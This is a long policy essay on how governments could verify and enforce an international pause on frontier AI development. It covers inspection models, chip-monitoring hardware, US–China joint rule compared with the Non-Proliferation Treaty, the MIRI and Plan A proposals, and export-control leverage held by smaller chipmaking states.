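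Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to visit the palaces where he lived and question the security service that had hidden his weapons programmes, which also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He therefore obstructed inspections, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt, although he had suspended the programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman think that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That seems too confident, since the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have stopped on learning that he had no such weapons.

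Their example from the 1920s and 1930s seems stronger because the great powers limited some arms and not others. Battleships took years to build, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. The British objected that inspectors would discover how few weapons Britain had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

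Large data centres, like battleships, are few, slow to build and hard to hide. But the chips inside them are more like aircraft, because banned uses are hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial work. Inspectors might also see valuable secrets, such as a company's algorithms, its customers' data or military projects running on the same machines. They could learn where the power and cooling systems are, which would help anyone planning sabotage. Scher and Thiergart's methods for checking chips would therefore have to reveal very little beyond whether a banned training run was taking place.

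A neutral inspectorate could in principle report violations and keep everything else confidential. Both rivals would have to trust it to report any violations it found and to keep spies out, and Iraq's experience gives them reason to worry.

### A model of an AI pause

How much inspection two rivals need depends on how long each has to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026), calculates this for a pause in AI development. In his example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either country could secretly keep making its AI more capable, and the other would restart if it found out in time.

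Gan gives both countries the same payoffs. Surviving is worth 1 to each, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, they share control equally and each gets 2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

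| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A government that discovers a breakout in time gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It will therefore restart, and its rival knows this.

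Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme if there were one, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that they detect nothing during the whole window is e^(−m × w). A cheater gets 3.2 if they miss the programme and 1.0 if they find it, so on average it gets

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−m × w)

Cheating doesn't pay if this is no more than 2.5, the payoff from cooperating. So e^(−m × w) must be no more than 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. Taking logarithms gives

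m ≥ 0.383 / w

At the start of Gan's pause, the leader has 12 months to respond to a secret programme by the follower, so m must be at least 0.032. That standard is very low, since inspectors who only just met it would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the 12 months. Inspection this weak still deters cheating because the follower would gain only 0.7 if it succeeded and would lose 1.5 if caught.

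Monitoring also has to be worth its price. In Gan's example it costs each country 27 × m, which both pay in advance. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race before this cost, so neither country will accept a value of m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The least monitoring that deters equals the most that both will pay for when

0.383 / w = 0.0556

which gives a response window of 6.89 months. If either country has less time than that to respond, enough monitoring to deter its rival would cost more than the agreement is worth.

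### Why the time to respond shrinks

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind, yet it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first it gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's advances. As it catches up, there is less left to copy, and it has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause neither country's AI gets more capable, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of that power. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore does its own research twice as fast as it would have at the start of the pause, so it can close the unchanged gap between the two countries' AI sooner.

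| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Least m that deters | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the two countries would do better to race, which has a payoff of 1.0, than to pay for enough monitoring. Month 18.9 is far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, the proposal Gan set out to test.

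The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if a government needed two months to restart its programme, or if restarting took no time but computing power doubled every three months. Gan also suggests that the follower could commit to doing as much safety research as the leader. He estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and extend the agreement to month 25.5.

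A more direct remedy would be to stop adding chips. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because the follower's computing power grows, so a fixed stock of chips would keep that time constant. But a government could still secretly work on better algorithms, which could shorten the catch-up time in much the same way.

### Rivals with equal computing power

Gan finds that equals have less time to respond, which makes reciprocity harder even though each would have a strong programme to restart. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring it would require m to be 0.383 / 4.4, or 0.087, about 2.7 times the value required for the original follower. Neither country would pay for a value that high, so the agreement could not begin unless monitoring became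 cheaper. At half the cost, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and cooperation would at least be possible at the start.

If the two countries' AI was equally capable as well, a cheater would move ahead immediately. The time its rival had to respond would then depend on the size of a decisive lead. If a decisive lead took 12 months of progress at full speed, cooperation could last until month 12.4. If it took only six months, no agreement would work at Gan's baseline cost.

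China is somewhere between these cases. Gan's original follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training as China, which would give China about 6% of the American amount. On Gan's square-root assumption, China's own research would then run at about a quarter of the American speed. In the closest case he calculates, the follower's research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, and the agreement lasts only eight months. This comparison combines a rough estimate with an invented example, so it isn't a forecast, but it suggests that month 18.9 is optimistic for these two countries.

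A weak follower would be more tempted to cheat. If the leader expected to win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end before the third month.

### What the calculation leaves out

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. His claim that growing computing power leaves less time to respond seems sound, but his estimates in months depend on numbers he chose. He also treats the point when the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive, but in his own simulation the leader restarts after a 36-month pause and is still the first to reach AI better than the best human experts. The follower's temporary lead therefore matters in his model only if a government can do something important with it before then.

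Even when Gan's condition holds, a government might find the protection inadequate. At the deterrence threshold, a breakout has a 68% chance of escaping timely detection. Cutting this to 10% with a 12-month window would require an m of ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19, which is six times the deterrence level and more than three times the level both countries would accept. Gan's result also depends on the rival calculating as he does, and a leader who badly underestimated the risk of detection might cheat anyway and succeed.

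The monitoring costs also include only resources, and Gan notes that they leave out Coe and Vaynman's security problem, which could easily outweigh them. If a country feared that inspectors would steal its algorithms or prepare an attack, it would accept less monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner. Stolen algorithms would also help the follower catch up faster, so careless inspections could shorten the time they were meant to protect.

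Finally, Gan's inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors would constantly find missing chips, broken cameras and unexplained computing jobs, and each government would have to decide whether to end the treaty over them.

### Inspecting a data centre

The MIRI draft agreement would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues also expect intelligence agencies to look for hidden clusters by following chip sales, watching electricity use and recruiting informants. Similarly, under New START, each country used satellites to check what the other had declared.

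Scher and Thiergart say it is better to follow the chips than to search for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and a developer could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. The two think inspectors may therefore have to watch even fairly small sites.

One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas resembles the sensor at the INF missile factory. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions mostly send out short texts. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow only a low-bandwidth connection outside the group. The group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but would not need to see the operator's code.

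Rivals could also monitor AI chips with a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which is a secure processor attached to the chip. It could record what the chip does, compare this with what the operator declared, and restrict the chip's communication with other chips. A sealed case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Rivals could then check a claim about the chip's work without seeing the work, which would greatly reduce Coe and Vaynman's problem.

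Rivals would still have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening encryption standards, and that a flaw hidden in a chip might be even harder to find. They suggest that rivals could design the processor together. If the rivals could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Each side could then trust the result without trusting the other's processor.

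Testing would catch some tampering in the factory. If inspectors took apart one chip in every thousand, the chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips would be

1 − 0.999^1,000

or about 63%, and for 5,000 altered chips it would be over 99%. This is useful against a large illegal training run, which needs many chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a spy might need to compromise only one chip to steal a powerful model, and testing would almost certainly miss a single chip.

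### How much of this is ready

Governments could start the simplest inspections immediately. Counting chips and installing cameras require permission to enter a building but no new technology. Bandwidth limits would probably need only small changes to existing equipment. With these two methods, each government could learn how many chips its rival had declared and prevent some of them from working together on a large run.

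The more discreet methods are further from being ready. Inspectors who re-run a sample of a chip's work need a data centre that both sides trust to protect the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the flexHEG processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Getting rival governments to trust the processor could take much longer. Aarne and Petrie expect that a first international standard would be a stopgap based on existing commercial technology, which companies often design in a hurry and without foreign intelligence services in mind.

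In late 2025 Scher and colleagues still relied on physical access at the start of the treaty, and on better chips to reduce the number of inspections later. Gan's paper of November 2026 likewise leaves open how well such methods would work in practice. The United States and China have not opened their AI data centres to each other's inspectors, so nobody knows how these methods would perform against a government trying hard to defeat them.

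The methods available now are the most intrusive. If the two countries signed a treaty tomorrow, they would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres. They could wait for better chips, but they would meanwhile add many more of the old ones, which inspectors would then have to find and monitor.

### After inspectors find a violation

Inspectors can make violations more likely to be detected, but they can't make anyone respond. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish it. The American and Russian officials who met to settle disputes under the START treaties decided by consensus, so either government could block a finding against itself. Either government would have the same power on the Executive Council in the MIRI draft.

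A government can respond to a violation by resuming its own programme without anyone's agreement, but this does not stop the violator's programme, and the violator keeps whatever it has learned. When the United States left the INF Treaty over a banned Russian missile, both countries became free to build such missiles. The equivalent in AI would be a race in which the violator starts somewhat ahead.

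In Gan's example, restarting also raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. A government will accept this if it cares enough about control of advanced AI. Gan also tries the much higher risks from his simulation, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to let the follower advance alone, so its threat to restart would not be credible. About six months of safety research would reduce the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much.

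The MIRI draft agreement depends on governments coming to fear superintelligence, but a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would not build it to punish a rival for doing so. This is a serious problem for the agreement when only one government is afraid, because the other could cheat without expecting its rival to race. If both were equally afraid, neither would want to cheat.

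Governments might do better with smaller responses. In 2023 the United States kept to the warhead limits but withheld the same information that Russia was withholding. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster in China, the American government could similarly withdraw a cluster of the same size from monitoring until China declared its own. This would punish minor cheating without ending the treaty, though it would be too weak against a breakout that was close to success.

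Only a country with a frontier AI programme can use these penalties. Kenya or Norway could send inspectors to an American data centre if the United States admitted them, but if the inspectors found a violation, neither country would have a frontier programme to restart.

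## Joint rule by the United States and China

A country with no frontier AI programme cannot punish the United States or China by restarting one, but the two together could punish almost any other country. They could agree on limits for themselves and make all other countries keep them. This would be a condominium, an arrangement in which two or more great powers manage a matter jointly and expect other states to follow their decisions.

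Joint rule takes two steps. First, the United States and China agree on what each will give up, which they can enforce on each other only through inspections and the threat to resume what they gave up. Then they both refuse chips, trade and protection to any other country that breaks the limits. Each step depends on the other. Unless the two powers have already agreed, a small state cut off by one can usually turn to the other. And neither power will stop its own programme if it expects a third country to continue and overtake them both.

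Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, thought this sort of management was part of a great power's job. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977) he argued that great powers have special rights and duties. In his view, they should keep their rivalry under control and may use their superior strength to give other states some direction. He thought other states would tolerate this only if the great powers did not flaunt their position and met some of those states' demands. In "The Great Irresponsibles?" (1980) he doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union were doing this job.

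### How Washington and Moscow made the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent is American and Soviet cooperation on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman describe it as collusion between two rivals who both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States had pursued this aim since 1945 against friends as well as enemies, and was willing to work with the Soviet Union to achieve it.

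West Germany was the main obstacle to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. Soviet leaders refused any treaty that would allow this. After the United States dropped the plan, the two governments agreed in late 1966 on wording that barred nuclear states from giving anyone else control of their weapons. In return, the Soviet Union accepted that American bombs could stay in Europe under American guard.

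In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva, which they chaired together. They had left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other countries won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one, but they were amending a text that Washington and Moscow had written. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers.

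Each superpower then had to keep its own allies from building nuclear weapons. The United States gave West Germany a seat on a new NATO committee for nuclear planning and kept its troops there, and West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 after a change of government. The United States treated South Korea and Taiwan much more roughly in the 1970s. The Soviet Union made its Eastern European allies return the used fuel from their Soviet-built power reactors so that they could not extract the plutonium. It also persuaded North Korea to join the treaty in 1985 by promising it reactors. The Soviet Union had already failed with China, which built its own bomb after the Soviets promised it a sample in 1957 and broke the promise two years later.

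Sometimes the superpowers worked together directly. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the Americans, whose own photographs confirmed it. Several Western governments then pressed South Africa to call off the test. South Africa did so but went on to build six nuclear weapons in secret.

The United States and the Soviet Union never managed to act together against another great power. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would move against China's nuclear programme or let the United States do it. Khrushchev was not interested. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's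 nuclear sites, but the Americans were unwilling to go along with one.

Rivalry also protected some smaller states. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghans fighting Soviet troops, so it mostly overlooked Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990, after the Soviet troops had left.

The United States and the Soviet Union hardly took the first step of joint rule, which is to restrain themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged them only to negotiate about disarmament, and the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. They could easily agree to deny others weapons that they kept themselves. Under a halt to superintelligence, the United States and China would have to give up what they forbade to others. The nuclear precedent is therefore good evidence that rivals can police third countries together,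 but much weaker evidence that they can restrain themselves.

### What the MIRI draft agreement lets the two do to others

The MIRI draft agreement does include the first step, since its ceilings apply equally to American, Chinese and all other developers, but it gives countries unequal roles in running the treaty.

If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations, American or Chinese inspectors could stop the project, and both governments would see whatever the inspectors learned. Brazil would have no matching power over a training run in California, and at first it would have no seat on the Executive Council.

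A government that dislikes American and Chinese supervision can stay outside the treaty, but the embargo on non-members would prevent most of what it could otherwise do in AI.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council partly because AI changes quickly, and a body of two can revise the rules faster than a conference of nearly two hundred governments. They expect to add powerful states and those with particular leverage over AI development. They admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement, and that it would make some forms of authoritarian abuse possible, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse.

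### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a form of joint rule under which the United States and China would keep developing AI for most of the time the arrangement lasted. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, announces a long scenario called Plan A, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

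In the scenario, according to Gan, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. Gan's own model gives a pause much less time than that. Each government declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, which quotes the scenario at length, adds that all new training stops during the initial negotiations. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The companies keep the models' weights, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy.

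Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Assuming that China would hide the rest and train the most dangerous AI it could, the group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. The two countries therefore cannot wait forever. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together, then use AI as able as the best human experts to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

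Kokotajlo's group also expects treaties to end, as the START treaties did after about thirty years, so it would rather resume development under good conditions than have a longer ban collapse into a race. This is a serious argument against a ban with no end date, such as the one MIRI drafted. But the argument holds only if genius-level AI is safe enough to use during the wait, which MIRI would dispute.

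In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that the deal would start with the United States and China and then take in every state with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. He did not want a single global regulator. Alexander describes the countries that join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produces. He says their membership is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. He also calls chip-making places outside the United States and China "client states kept on very short leashes". The Dutch government's decision to give way over Nexperia lends that description some support.

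The table compares the two proposals with the nuclear treaty.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the leading powers | A duty to negotiate on disarmament | The same ceilings as everyone | A shared ceiling, which rises over time |
| Limits on other states | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | The same ceilings as everyone | The rules the leading powers agree on |
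| What other states receive | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | Computing for permitted uses and promises of security | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth |
| Who can change the rules | A majority that includes every nuclear-armed member | The United States and China together | Mainly the United States and China, by bargaining |

Plan A offers other countries by far the most on paper. A government that expects AI to make the world many times richer might reasonably give up a vote in return for a share of that wealth, if it believed it would be paid.

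### Settling disagreements between the two

Plan A describes chip inspections in detail but explains very little about how the two governments would decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply to the scenario, argues that this leaves out half of the agreement. In a episode of the scenario set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it is in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. In the scenario, the world ends up banning whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

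The critic objects that people usually make agreements to avoid settling each dispute by a contest of strength. The World Trade Organization's courts, for example, were supposed to let a weaker country win a case that it would have lost in a trade war. A member of the Plan A team replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through, with each side able to see the other's research, would be much better than the present. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the critic's further point that a procedure for settling disputes looks hard to agree on. China would not accept a procedure that gave the United States the last word, nor would the United States accept one that gave it to China, and neither would like other countries to hold the deciding vote.

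Consensus, the MIRI draft's answer, avoids that problem and produces deadlock instead. What a deadlock does depends on what happens in the meantime. If American and Chinese inspectors disagree about the Brazilian training run, it doesn't go ahead, which is the cautious result. But if the two governments disagree about lowering the ceiling of 10^24 operations, the ceiling stays where it is while algorithms improve. At the recent rate of about three times a year, three years of deadlock would make a run at the ceiling worth

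3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times as much computation as when the treaty began. The research restrictions should slow this down, but they are also the part of the treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check. A ceiling that fell automatically each year unless both governments agreed to keep it would be safer.

Deadlock would also protect the two powers' allies. If inspectors found a hidden cluster in a country that China wanted to keep as an ally, China could block a finding against it, much as the United States overlooked Pakistan's bomb. The MIRI draft would still let the United States take protective action alone, but joint rule would have failed in that case, because the United States would be enforcing the treaty against China's wishes.

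### When the two agree too easily

If the United States and China could impose AI limits on every country, they could also relax those limits whenever it suited them both. They might loosen them because their companies want to release new products, or exempt military AI because their generals want the exemption. Other countries would share the resulting danger without having a vote on the decision.

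Let B be what the two powers gain by raising the ceiling, x the added chance of a catastrophe, C its cost to the world and s the share of that cost that falls on the two of them. If they consider only themselves, they raise the ceiling when

B > s × x × C

Suppose that raising the ceiling would gain the two powers $2,000 billion (B) but add one percentage point (x) to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $500,000 billion (C). The expected harm to the world is then $5,000 billion. But the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people, so they might count only a fifth of the harm, or $1,000 billion. They would then raise the ceiling even though the world as a whole would lose. These figures are invented, and in an extinction the two powers would lose everything too. Still, the example shows that fear of AI does not fully align the two governments' interests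 with everyone else's.

A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a harsher version of this point, arguing that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that gives more power to whoever carries it out, and that the two governments would always choose the second. For instance, they could keep the inspections but drop the rules that stop them from reading what people write to AI systems. The Plan A team answers that its version would at least leave more companies in more countries with frontier AI and let the public see how developers train it. Those protections would help only if the two governments kept them once they could remove them. Still, it seems too strong to say that the governments would always choose the plan that gives them more power. The superpowers accepted several changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty they had not wanted, because they needed other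 countries to sign it.

### Russia, India, France and Britain

The four other powers most likely to object cannot build frontier AI on the scale of the United States and China, but between them they have vetoes and nuclear weapons that could shield a hidden project. France and Britain also have good AI researchers, whom the enforcers of a restrictive treaty would have to win over or monitor.

France and China refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and both denounced it as an arrangement the superpowers had made for their own benefit. France said it would behave as though it had signed, while China helped Pakistan build its bomb. The treaty survived anyway, so joint rule by the United States and China could probably tolerate a few powerful outsiders, provided they don't give other countries too much help with AI. That help is somewhat easier to limit because AI depends on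 chips, and Russia doesn't make frontier chips that it could supply to others.

The obvious offer to them is membership of the council, but each new member adds a veto. If every member independently blocked one proposal in ten, a council of two would pass 81% of proposals and a council of six would pass 53%. The two founders could admit the others without a veto, but India, which has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council, is unlikely to be satisfied with that. Consultation, money and a share of the chips might be enough for Britain. It is harder to see what would satisfy Russia, which would be accepting American and Chinese inspectors from a weaker position than it held in any of its nuclear treaties.

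### If one country pulls ahead

The leader has the most to lose from joint rule, because an equal partnership gives away its lead. Let w be the leader's chance of winning a race if no catastrophe occurs, x the chance of catastrophe in a race, and y the chance of catastrophe under the agreement. If the agreement divides control equally and a race gives it all to the winner, the leader prefers the agreement when

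½ × (1 − y) > w × (1 − x)

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, as Gan reports it, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when developers go at full speed and about 40% when governments cap the risk each company may take. The left side, the value of the agreement, is then 0.30, while the right side, the value of racing, is at most 0.25, so even a leader certain of winning should want the agreement. But if a race carried a 25% risk and the agreement 10%, the leader would refuse once w, its chance of winning, passed 60%.

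The calculation also depends on how each government rates its own chances. The AI Futures Project expects China to sign because China will be losing. The critic doubts that Chinese leaders will think they are losing, because although American models are ahead, China produces more batteries, power plants, industrial robots and electricity. If each government gave itself a 70% chance of winning in the second example, both would refuse, although they could not both be right. The Plan A team replies, correctly, that an American government that saw China catching up would become keener on a deal. However, China might then lose interest.

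An agreement could also come under strain long after both countries had signed it. Alexander imagines AI helping the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years the United States would have grown about nine times as much as China, and could crush it without breaking any limit on AI. Plan A therefore confines this growth to special economic zones that both countries monitor, which gives the condominium control of much more than data centres.

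Plan A relies on what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to deter either side from leaving the deal. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips before they could. The same would happen to the American chips in Mongolia. Each country could therefore destroy much of the other's computing power but would lose much of its own. Canada and Mongolia would receive money and jobs, but there is a good chance they would be the first places invaded.

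Ending the arrangement would hurt both countries, but not necessarily equally. The critic points out that if China's economy relied less on AI chips, it might gain an advantage if both countries lost theirs, and so China might end the deal on purpose. Leaders would also lack a signal to act as clear as a missile on a radar screen, and would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI is dangerous. Meanwhile, under the plan, the two countries would build many more data centres. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that this makes sense only if verification and the threat of destruction are both reliable and there is a lot to gain from moving quickly. If the destruction failed, the race would restart with far more chips than before.

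Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who proposed Plan A give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They think that the deal, once made, would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that the plan implicitly gives the American government China's ability to direct industry and makes the Chinese government as open to auditors as America's.

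### The US–China dialogue of 2026

So far, the two governments have done little more than start talking. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced in a fact sheet a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. It also promised a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

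Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

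The White House had promised the next meeting of the AI dialogue by November, and Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. On 17 November, the day before the regional summit in Shenzhen opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as expected. Neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The summit went ahead, but it is unclear whether officials held AI talks there.

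None of this limits AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down. Neither government has agreed to cap training runs, declare its chips or admit the other's inspectors. The incident channel might still prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack on a data centre. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit the number of their missiles until 1972.

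## What smaller states can do to a great power

If the United States and China fail to restrain each other, or if they agree to relax their limits, other countries can put some pressure on them. Some make things needed to produce AI chips, many have customers AI companies want, and together they account for more than half of the world economy.

### Withholding a vital supply

Making a chip can take over a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A factory that lacks one of these chemicals may have to stop production. A government can withhold an export licence overnight, but the buyer feels the effect only when its stocks run down or its machines wear out.

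The Netherlands has the most experience of this. In 2019, under American pressure, its government kept ASML from selling China a machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposed each layer of a chip several times. This is slower and wastes more silicon, but it works well enough to make chips several generations behind the best.

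Buyers that see an export ban coming will stockpile. In 2023 the Dutch government restricted the better DUV machines too, but ASML could sell a slightly older model without a licence until September 2024. Chinese firms bought about 90 machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, close to 70% of ASML's sales of the type. *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026) cites a Washington think tank's estimate that Chinese firms now have 343 immersion DUV scanners.

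ASML could also stop servicing these machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that the share of working chips would then fall within 12 to 18 months, but it names no source. A ban on new machines would take longer to have an effect, because it affects only factories that are not yet equipped. China is also building its own machines. CNews, a Russian technology site, relays a report that Chinese firms planned to make five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, still less than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2025. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* describes the further objection that Chinese engineers who had to maintain ASML's machines themselves would learn to build better ones.

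Still, the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, has helped hold back China's chip industry for years. It did so at the request of another great power, the United States, which now wants it to do more. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American export rules before the United States imposed them itself. It would stop ASML from selling or servicing DUV machines of this type in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

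The Dutch would find it much harder to use ASML against the United States. Most of the EUV machines that print American AI chips are in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan as well. ASML also makes much of its EUV light source in San Diego, and the American government could block its export. American rules already restrict what ASML can do elsewhere. In 2024, ASML's departing chief executive said the company could service some advanced machines in China only if it used no American parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools*.

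A halt to Taiwanese chip production would hurt the United States sooner, probably within a few months. If the world's stock of computing grows as fast as chip sales, doubling every nine months, a buyer cut off today would in nine months have half the computing it had expected, and in eighteen months a quarter, though its existing chips would keep working. Taiwan would also be cutting off the country that arms it against China, and Taiwan's main chipmaker already makes some AI chips in Arizona, under American jurisdiction.

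South Korea makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, and AI chips cannot ship without memory. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) notes that South Korea sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024. The paper argues that South Korea gains bargaining power by keeping the United States and China unsure what it will do. It would lose much of that power by cutting either of them off. In 2017, after South Korea let the United States install a missile defence system there, the number of Chinese tourists fell by about half.

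Japanese companies supply much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on chips. It spoils within months, so buyers cannot stockpile it for long. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licences for photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Korean companies had little in stock, but they found other suppliers and no major factory stopped. Japan also approved some shipments, so a complete ban would have been harsher.

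The times in the table are rough judgements, apart from the estimate for servicing Dutch machines.

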